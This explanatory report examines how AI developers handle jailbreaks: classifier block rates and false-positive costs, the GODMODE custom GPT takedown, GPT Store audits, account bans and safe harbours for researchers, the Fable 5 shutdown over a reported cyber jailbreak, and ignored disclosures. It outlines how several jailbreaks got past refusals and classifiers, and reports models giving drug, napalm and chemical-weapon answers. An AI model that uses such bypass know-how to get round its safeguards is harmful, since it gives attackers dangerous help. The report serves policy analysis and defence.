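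Discovery times are similarly mixed. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the original system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own accounts. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming produced none for the final version, but its one high-risk break took only 30 hours to find.

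The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the new design achieved. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the original design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so much of the fall probably came from different training, thresholds or rules. The final version refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier looks for biology or cybersecurity content and passes it to a slower one that reasons about whether to block it. On deliberately difficult test cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology content and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity content. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, which it has to train separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ between models. A developer that relies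 on such classifiers therefore needs new ones ready for every launch, when people are most eager to try jailbreaks.

### What a tenth of a percentage point costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them use a new jailbreak. The developer updates its classifier, which now blocks 99 of the 100 but has a false positive rate 0.1 percentage points higher than before. Since nearly all 10 million requests are harmless, the update blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests a day, or about 101 for each attack it stops. The developer can truthfully report that the update blocks 99% of attacks without mentioning the additional harmless requests it blocks.

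The update is worthwhile only if stopping one attack matters more than avoiding about 100 unnecessary refusals. That seems true if the jailbreak unlocks a step towards a biological weapon, but not if it unlocks explicit song lyrics. The number of refusals per attack stopped also depends on how many people use the jailbreak. If a viral post led to 10,000 attacks a day, the same update would stop 9,900 of them, or about one for each harmless request it blocked. Once interest faded, it would again block more harmless requests for each attack it stopped, unless the developer loosened the classifier.

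Developers can also make each false positive less disruptive for users. When a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5. OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry blocked requests on less capable models. The user gets a weaker answer instead of none, though this is little help to someone who needed the stronger model.

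A developer could easily miss a small rise in refusals before release. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, where an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean about five extra refusals, too few to measure precisely. Cunningham and colleagues instead ran their final system in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Even an accurate average can hide a large effect on a small group. For example, the first Constitutional Classifiers caused a more noticeable rise in refusals for people asking about chemistry.

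### Narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier blocked almost all biology queries, so people with biology questions were affected most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did this deliberately because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people who never ask about biology.

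Anthropic then repeated much the same update cycle, this time to reduce false positives. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised constitution, and retrained the classifier. They checked that it still generally blocked harmful content and dual-use research, which could be used for either medicine or weapons.

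Anthropic announced the new version on 7 August. In its testing, the updated system handed about 85% fewer biology requests to Opus 5. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework should notice the biggest difference, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which a looser threshold alone would not have achieved.

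Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for attacks. The broad classifier probably stopped some jailbreaks just by blocking the whole subject, including harmful questions reworded to look innocent. The narrower classifier has to detect that those questions are harmful. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic plans to offer professionals in those fields its strongest biology capabilities through vetted access.

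## What do takedowns and account bans achieve?

Takedowns and account bans affect far fewer people than a stricter classifier does. But neither changes the model, so anyone who has a copy of the jailbreak may still be able to use it.

### The GODMODE takedown

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured and can share with others. The builder writes a system prompt and can add files or connections to outside services, but does not retrain the model. In 2024 any paying ChatGPT user could build one and list it in the GPT Store, a public catalogue that OpenAI opened that January. The store's terms banned attempts to get around OpenAI's safeguards. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) lists warnings, limits on sharing and exclusion from the store among the possible penalties for builders who broke OpenAI's rules.

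On 29 May 2024, about two weeks after posting the GPT-4o prompt, Pliny published GODMODE GPT, a custom GPT with a built-in jailbreak prompt. Users could open a link and type a question without copying a prompt. Pliny announced it on X with screenshots of answers about making drugs and napalm. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), the post went moderately viral, the news site Futurism covered it, and OpenAI removed the GPT a few hours after it appeared. Futurism's staff had already tried it by then, and it answered their questions about illegal drugs and hotwiring a car.

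OpenAI told Futurism that it was aware of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies", as BGR reported. The takedown removed the easiest way to use the jailbreak, which probably stopped many casual users. But Pliny's thread on X stayed up, including the screenshots, and Pliny still had the prompt and an audience to share it with.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI fixed the underlying weakness when it removed GODMODE. BGR's reporter was certain that the company had also taken steps against similar GPTs, but this was an assumption. OpenAI could have tried to fix the weakness, since it hosts custom GPTs' system prompts and so had the full text of the jailbreak. Outsiders can't see those prompts, and after the removal they could no longer rerun GODMODE to check for a patch.

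An earlier case suggests OpenAI sometimes did more than remove a listing. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes a TechCrunch survey that found GPTs advertised as jailbreaks, some of which worked. It says these had since been "tamed", which could mean OpenAI changed the model, its filters or the GPTs themselves.

### Policing the whole GPT Store

OpenAI could find GODMODE easily because Pliny advertised it. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for less famous cases by searching the store for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. The searches catalogued 755,297 GPTs. A language model and human reviewers identified 2,051 whose names, descriptions or suggested questions openly broke OpenAI's rules, for example by offering help with fraud or malware.

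On 11 September the researchers reported the 1,804 such GPTs they had found so far. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. This was the largest removal of such GPTs in their data, so the report very likely prompted it. They saw only five builders recreate a GPT that OpenAI had removed, although they could easily have missed a builder who returned with a new account and a blander description. By 12 November they had another 247 GPTs to report.

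Builders who hide their intentions are harder to police. Shen and colleagues also checked the web domains that appeared in GPTs and found 446 GPTs with domains that security scanners had labelled malicious, mostly for phishing or malware. Some of these posed as legitimate services, such as trading platforms, and had passed OpenAI's review.

The 2,051 GPTs in the openly rule-breaking group were made by 1,634 builders, or about 1.3 each, so banning the builders would have achieved little more than removing the GPTs. This may not be true of every category. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical GPTs, found that a small group of builders had made a large share of the noncompliant ones, so a few bans there could have removed many GPTs.

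In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested how GPTs behave rather than how their builders describe them. They searched the store for romantic companions, cybersecurity tools and academic helpers, using keywords such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", and were able to test 782 of the 821 GPTs they found. They used GPT-4o to write five direct requests for each GPT, based on its description, and to check the answers against a detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT failed if any answer broke those rules.

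By this standard 459 GPTs, or 58.7%, failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The judge agreed with human labels about 97.5% of the time, but this was checked on only 40 answers. The overall figure also depends heavily on the mix of categories, and the researchers had searched for the kinds of GPT most likely to break particular rules. The study therefore does not show that over half of custom ChatGPT assistants violate OpenAI's policies, although an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents carried that headline when the study drew attention in 2026.

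The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company replied that it was interested and pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs disappeared from the store, including ones for simulating romantic partners, cheating on academic work and malicious hacking.

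Seven is far fewer than the 1,316 removals that followed the GPTracker report. One likely reason is that a moderator can quickly confirm a violation in a GPT's name or description, while one bad answer out of five takes longer to check and may not be the builder's fault.

Rodriguez and colleagues took 688 of the sets of requests they had given to custom GPTs and reran them on ordinary GPT-4. Of the 382 sets that had produced a violation from a custom GPT, 348 (91%) also produced one from GPT-4. Even if OpenAI had removed all 382 custom GPTs, a user could have taken most of the same sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT and got at least one answer that broke the same rules. Customisation increased violations somewhat. In 34 cases only the custom GPT broke the rules, compared with 14 where only GPT-4 did. Some romantic GPTs also adopted personas or advertised outside services, which the base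 model did not do.

The study used direct requests, not jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about cases like GODMODE. But it suggests that takedowns work best when the builder added the harmful part, such as a jailbreak prompt or a phishing link. When the base model already gives the harmful answer, the developer has to change the model or its classifiers.

OpenAI could also search for violations itself instead of waiting for reports. Testing all 782 GPTs cost the researchers $10.06, or about 1.3 cents each, compared with their estimate of about $1.25 for five minutes of a human moderator's time. At the same rate, testing every GPT in the GPTracker catalogue would cost less than $10,000. Automated tests would still miss GPTs that violate policy only in long conversations or after a more deceptive request.

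### Warnings and bans

An account ban goes further than a takedown because it stops the user from building a replacement or testing new prompts from the same account. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they did so, but acted against users who continually submitted prompts that broke its policies. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these two kinds of user apart.

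This became a public dispute in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and hides most of that reasoning. OpenAI emailed warnings to users who tried to get the model to reveal it. In one email, quoted by Landymore in Futurism, OpenAI warned that further violations could lead to the user losing access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1. That would have been a narrower penalty than losing the whole account.

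Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received one of the warnings. He wrote that his jailbreaking attempts had put him on the "get banned list" although he was doing research, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. The warnings may well have discouraged casual probing, but neither article indicates how many people stopped.

OpenAI had also started to treat a published research method as a violation of its terms. Google DeepMind researchers had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, including personal information. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT afterwards flagged such requests as a possible violation. The warning may have protected the people whose data was exposed, but anyone checking whether the flaw remained now risked breaking the terms.

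In 2025 OpenAI banned Pliny's account, then reinstated it and apologised. The apology suggests that the company came to see the ban as a mistake. Even a permanent ban would have had a limited effect, because it would not have removed Pliny's following on X, the prompts already in circulation or Pliny's access to other developers' models.

Mistaken bans are hard to count. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million that the January edition gave for the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same half-year and overturned 42,000 bans, just over a tenth of the appeals. The overturned bans are only about 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have had a good case. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also lists grounds for a ban unrelated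 to jailbreaking, such as opening an account from an unsupported location, so the eightfold rise is not evidence of more jailbreaking.

### Do bans deter the wrong people?

Many researchers worry that bans discourage people who look for flaws in order to get them fixed. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's model could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning and blocked credit cards and email addresses. Replacing the accounts soon cost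 hundreds of dollars.

The paper argues that the fear of losing an account does harm even when no one is banned. Researchers may choose less sensitive topics, share findings only with close contacts, or wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Some prefer open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they can attack on their own computers with no account to lose. As a result, the products that most people use may get less scrutiny.

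The evidence for this is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such research. As they acknowledge, the sample leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem. They also note that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a developer would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. In the United States, this would cover claims under the main anti-hacking law and the copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. The developer would not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The promise could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

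A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, which a promise not to sue does not do. The paper suggests two ways to run it:

- Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys, and would be responsible for any misuse.
- The developer could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review, and restore any account it had suspended over good-faith research.

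OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper, though the paper still found the scope somewhat unclear.

The main argument against exempting testers is that bans for repeated misuse are themselves a safeguard. Suppose again that a classifier blocks 24 of every 25 attempts with a modified jailbreak. If the developer bans each account after five blocked attempts, an account has only about an 18.5% chance of getting an attempt through before it is banned (1 − 0.96⁵), so the attacker will need five or six accounts on average. That is a real obstacle if each new account requires a fresh phone number or credit card, but it barely slows the attacker if accounts are free.

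The same rule would rarely affect ordinary users. If the classifier wrongly blocks an average of one in 1,000 harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them has about a 0.4% chance of reaching the five blocks that trigger a ban. A ban after the first block would shut out about 63% of such users. These figures assume that blocks are independent, which they would not be for a chemistry teacher who might trigger the classifier every day. A researcher testing the classifier would reach five blocks as fast as an attacker.

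Longpre and colleagues respond that a safe harbour need not help attackers, because protection would depend on a person's conduct, and anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This is convincing for lawsuits, where a court can examine the conduct afterwards, but less so for bans, because the developer has to decide while the possible misuse is still going on. Approving people in advance would largely solve that problem for those at universities and nonprofits, but pseudonymous jailbreakers would probably have to rely on appeals.

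Many people who post viral jailbreaks would not qualify for the two proposed safe harbours, which require researchers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A developer could adopt both in full and still ban someone who posts a working jailbreak on launch day.

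## How did a reported jailbreak take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Takedowns and bans leave the model running for everyone else, but in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for every customer to comply with a US government order. The model had launched three days earlier, and the order concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Fable 5's safeguards mattered because, according to Anthropic, the model without them could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

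In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. It also gave the model a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Company staff, private firms and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours attacking these defences without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible.

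### The viral claim

Two separate jailbreak claims followed that week. In the first, Pliny the Liberator posted publicly on X that Fable 5 was "liberated", with screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had bypassed only the model's conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and not its classifiers. The company considers something a true jailbreak only if it bypasses those core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

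Anthropic also examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company did not say which model had written the examples that Fable 5 had not, but Opus 4.8 is an obvious candidate, since it takes over whenever a classifier blocks Fable 5. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

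This rebuttal is plausible, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust because only Anthropic has the usage records. A technique that evades the classifiers might also go undetected in a later search of those records. The dispute is also partly about words, since refusal training is one of Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic did not deny that Pliny had got past it.

### The Amazon report

The second claim was first made in private. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they found a way around the model's cyber safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy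 spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that the cyber abilities of every leading model were a worry, not just Anthropic's.

It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. A Politico source cited by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss it.

Most of what outsiders know about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to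 turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic's account became slightly less reassuring. On 12 June, the company said a demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris called test scripts, since one way to check a fix is to try to trigger the flaw.

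Neither account describes Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in real software, the ability that made Mythos alarming. Yet officials in Washington seem to have feared that it could. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm review, summarises press reports that officials had heard of a method for unlocking this ability, along with working exploit code.

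Pliny's post may have added to the alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports from Amazon "and another cybersecurity researcher", whom it does not name. But Anthropic's timeline attributes the order to the Amazon report, and the administration's public account also refers to a single trusted partner.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

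On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the model off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central demand, under which Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

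The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic therefore could not give access to a French engineer in California, a customer in Paris, or its own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded foreign nationals in the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

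Business customers made the problem worse. Many companies connect Claude to their own software, so a request may come from an automated tool rather than a person logged in to Anthropic's website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a foreign employee could reach the model through such a tool. Anthropic would have had to know the nationalities of both its customers and their staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, and shutting off both models was the only safe way to comply that evening. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online.

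The letter's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, which has traditionally meant handing over something like source code. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

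The government's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The Harvard essay calls this unconvincing, because the export rules also leave out compiled software, which people can reverse-engineer with effort. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

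Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling models for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the standard applied to everyone. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

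David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks also said that Anthropic itself had pushed for rules treating Mythos as a cyberweapon. If so, a flaw in the safeguards between Mythos and the public is hard to dismiss as minor.

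The administration disputed the claim that its standard would stop every launch. An official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the capability level Mythos had reached, so none posed the same risk. On this view, the standard applied only to the most capable models. The official's argument does not show whether this jailbreak gave anyone access to Mythos-level abilities.

The two sides' accounts of the refusal conflict less than they seem to. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, and that Amodei had argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites Politico as reporting that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. So Amodei probably did decline to withdraw it. The accusation that Anthropic would not repair the flaw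 is less fair if the company really had only 90 minutes, because the classifier that eventually blocked the technique took up to 18 days. Anthropic could have lowered the blocking threshold much faster, but the technique looked so much like ordinary programming that this might have made Fable 5 useless for code. No public record shows whether either side suggested lowering the threshold.

The administration may also have had other motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models without certain limits. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours oversight of frontier models, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its reasons. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak,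 but the publication could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched. If that is right, the Amazon report may have affected when the government acted more than whether it did.

### What the security experts and the weaker models add

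Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that finding, repairing and testing flaws is everyday defensive work, and that the behaviour in the report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at that work. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The signatories argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

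The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper, and she acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not. They could judge from experience what other models do, but not what Amazon had found. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris herself as a reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. Kahn also counters that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

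The most useful evidence is Anthropic's comparison with other models. The company gave the tasks in the Amazon report to less capable models and found that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them produced it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

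This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker almost no extra help. It is weaker evidence of what the technique could unlock, because the flaws were known or planted, and a weak model may do well on those. A better test would use the technique on Fable 5 with difficult targets where Mythos 5 succeeds and Opus 4.8 fails. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison covers only the tasks Amazon chose.

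### The return and the new classifier

Access came back in stages. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted US organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government released this version first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because it knew who would be using it. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

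Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic trained the classifier in consultation with the government. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only one known technique, not all jailbreaks or even all cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic did not publish the number of test cases, the block rate before the update, or results for reworded versions of the request. Rewordings matter because there are many ordinary ways to ask a coding assistant to repair code. As with any 99% block rate, an attacker who keeps retrying may still get through.

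When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The update may therefore have made very little difference to what an attacker could get from the tasks in the Amazon report, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request. The better argument for the update is that it stops people from using the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 could do things that Opus 4.8 cannot.

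This also meant more false positives for programmers, though Anthropic gave no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was the outcome she had warned about. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so their defenders have to use a weaker model whenever the classifier misfires. She did not measure how often that happens either. Her original prediction was about half right, because Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but only by making the model less useful for defence.

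The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had just forced the model offline, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's wording applies this praise to both the old and new safeguards, though some coverage applied it only to the new ones; *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) is one example. The finding therefore supports Anthropic's view that Fable 5 was already well protected on 12 June, but does not show that the new classifier made it much safer. The public learned of the finding through Anthropic, which gave no figures.

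Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also began drafting a shared severity scale with other companies and opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

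Withdrawing a model stops a jailbreak immediately and completely, at least when the model runs only on servers the developer controls, but it also cuts off every other user. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled product, and a member of the UK parliament quoted by Nolan said British hospitals were among its users. Attackers could meanwhile switch to the other models that had passed Anthropic's comparison. Nobody has published evidence that attacks fell while Fable 5 was offline.

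### Restricting a model before anyone breaks it

OpenAI made the next major launch on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company did this at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation. OpenAI accepted this kind of access as the quickest route to a wide release but objected to making it the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders.

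A limited preview avoids the worst effect of a recall, which is that the public loses a tool it already depends on. It also gives the developer time to fix weaknesses before thousands of people start looking for them. But a small group of approved partners won't try everything the public would, so some jailbreaks will appear only after general release.

OpenAI made the models generally available in July, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in them, whereas Fable 5 had gone offline over a narrow jailbreak. The official's distinction between Mythos and everything else might justify the different treatment, but it was already getting harder to defend. OpenAI reported that its largest new model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, on a test of exploit writing. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI consulted the government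 before launch and had agreed to wait.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The aim, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is to make sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic is treating the likelihood of jailbreaks as a reason not to launch, instead of launching and fixing the problems people find.

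Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as first steps towards rules that should eventually bind every frontier developer. In another of these measures, separate from the release pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay is meant to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

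Voluntarily holding back a release seems to hurt a developer far less than a forced recall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, perhaps partly because the company already had a new product on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, three weeks before the essay, announced Fable 5.2 for all users and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply. The pause covers new models and did not withdraw either of these. If someone posts a working jailbreak of Fable 5.2, Anthropic will still have to respond while the model is in use, as it did in June.

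## How do developers decide that a jailbreak needs no fix?

Developers leave some jailbreaks unfixed even after people post them publicly or report them privately. A developer may ignore the report, declare jailbreaks outside the scope of its reporting programme, argue that the jailbreak gives attackers no real uplift, or accept that some jailbreaks will always work. Only the uplift argument requires staff to examine what the particular jailbreak does.

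### Silence

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak of its Grok models. The email went to the safety address that xAI's bounty programme gives for problems with its models, and it included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that xAI sent only an automated reply.

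The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, may have acted anyway. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a first-person account by a researcher at MATS, appears to describe the same jailbreak. The researcher wrote the prompt in September 2025 and found Grok 4 among the easiest models to break that autumn. In later tests with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, Grok models resisted the prompt much better. A new label for biological risk often appeared in their visible reasoning just before a refusal.

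This improvement must have come from the model rather than Grok's outer filter, which blocked 30% to 41% of the requests when the researcher sent them plainly but none when they were inside the jailbreak. SpaceXAI may have trained the model against the reported prompt, but broader safety training would explain the results equally well. The researcher could not confirm either explanation, and received no reply to the original email to show whether anyone had read it.

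Fire and colleagues (2025) had an experience similar to Barton-Cooper's when they told major developers about a universal jailbreak that worked on several leading models. *Dark LLMs*, their paper, describes the responses as often inadequate. The main idea behind the jailbreak had been online for more than seven months. According to the Guardian, several companies did not reply, and others answered that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programs.

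The evidence of inaction by the Chinese company DeepSeek is less direct. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. In the MATS researcher's tests, every DeepSeek model answered nearly all the requests when they were placed inside the jailbreak. It isn't clear that anyone had reported this prompt to DeepSeek, so the results show a lack of protection more than a decision to ignore a warning. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, which limits what the company could have fixed.

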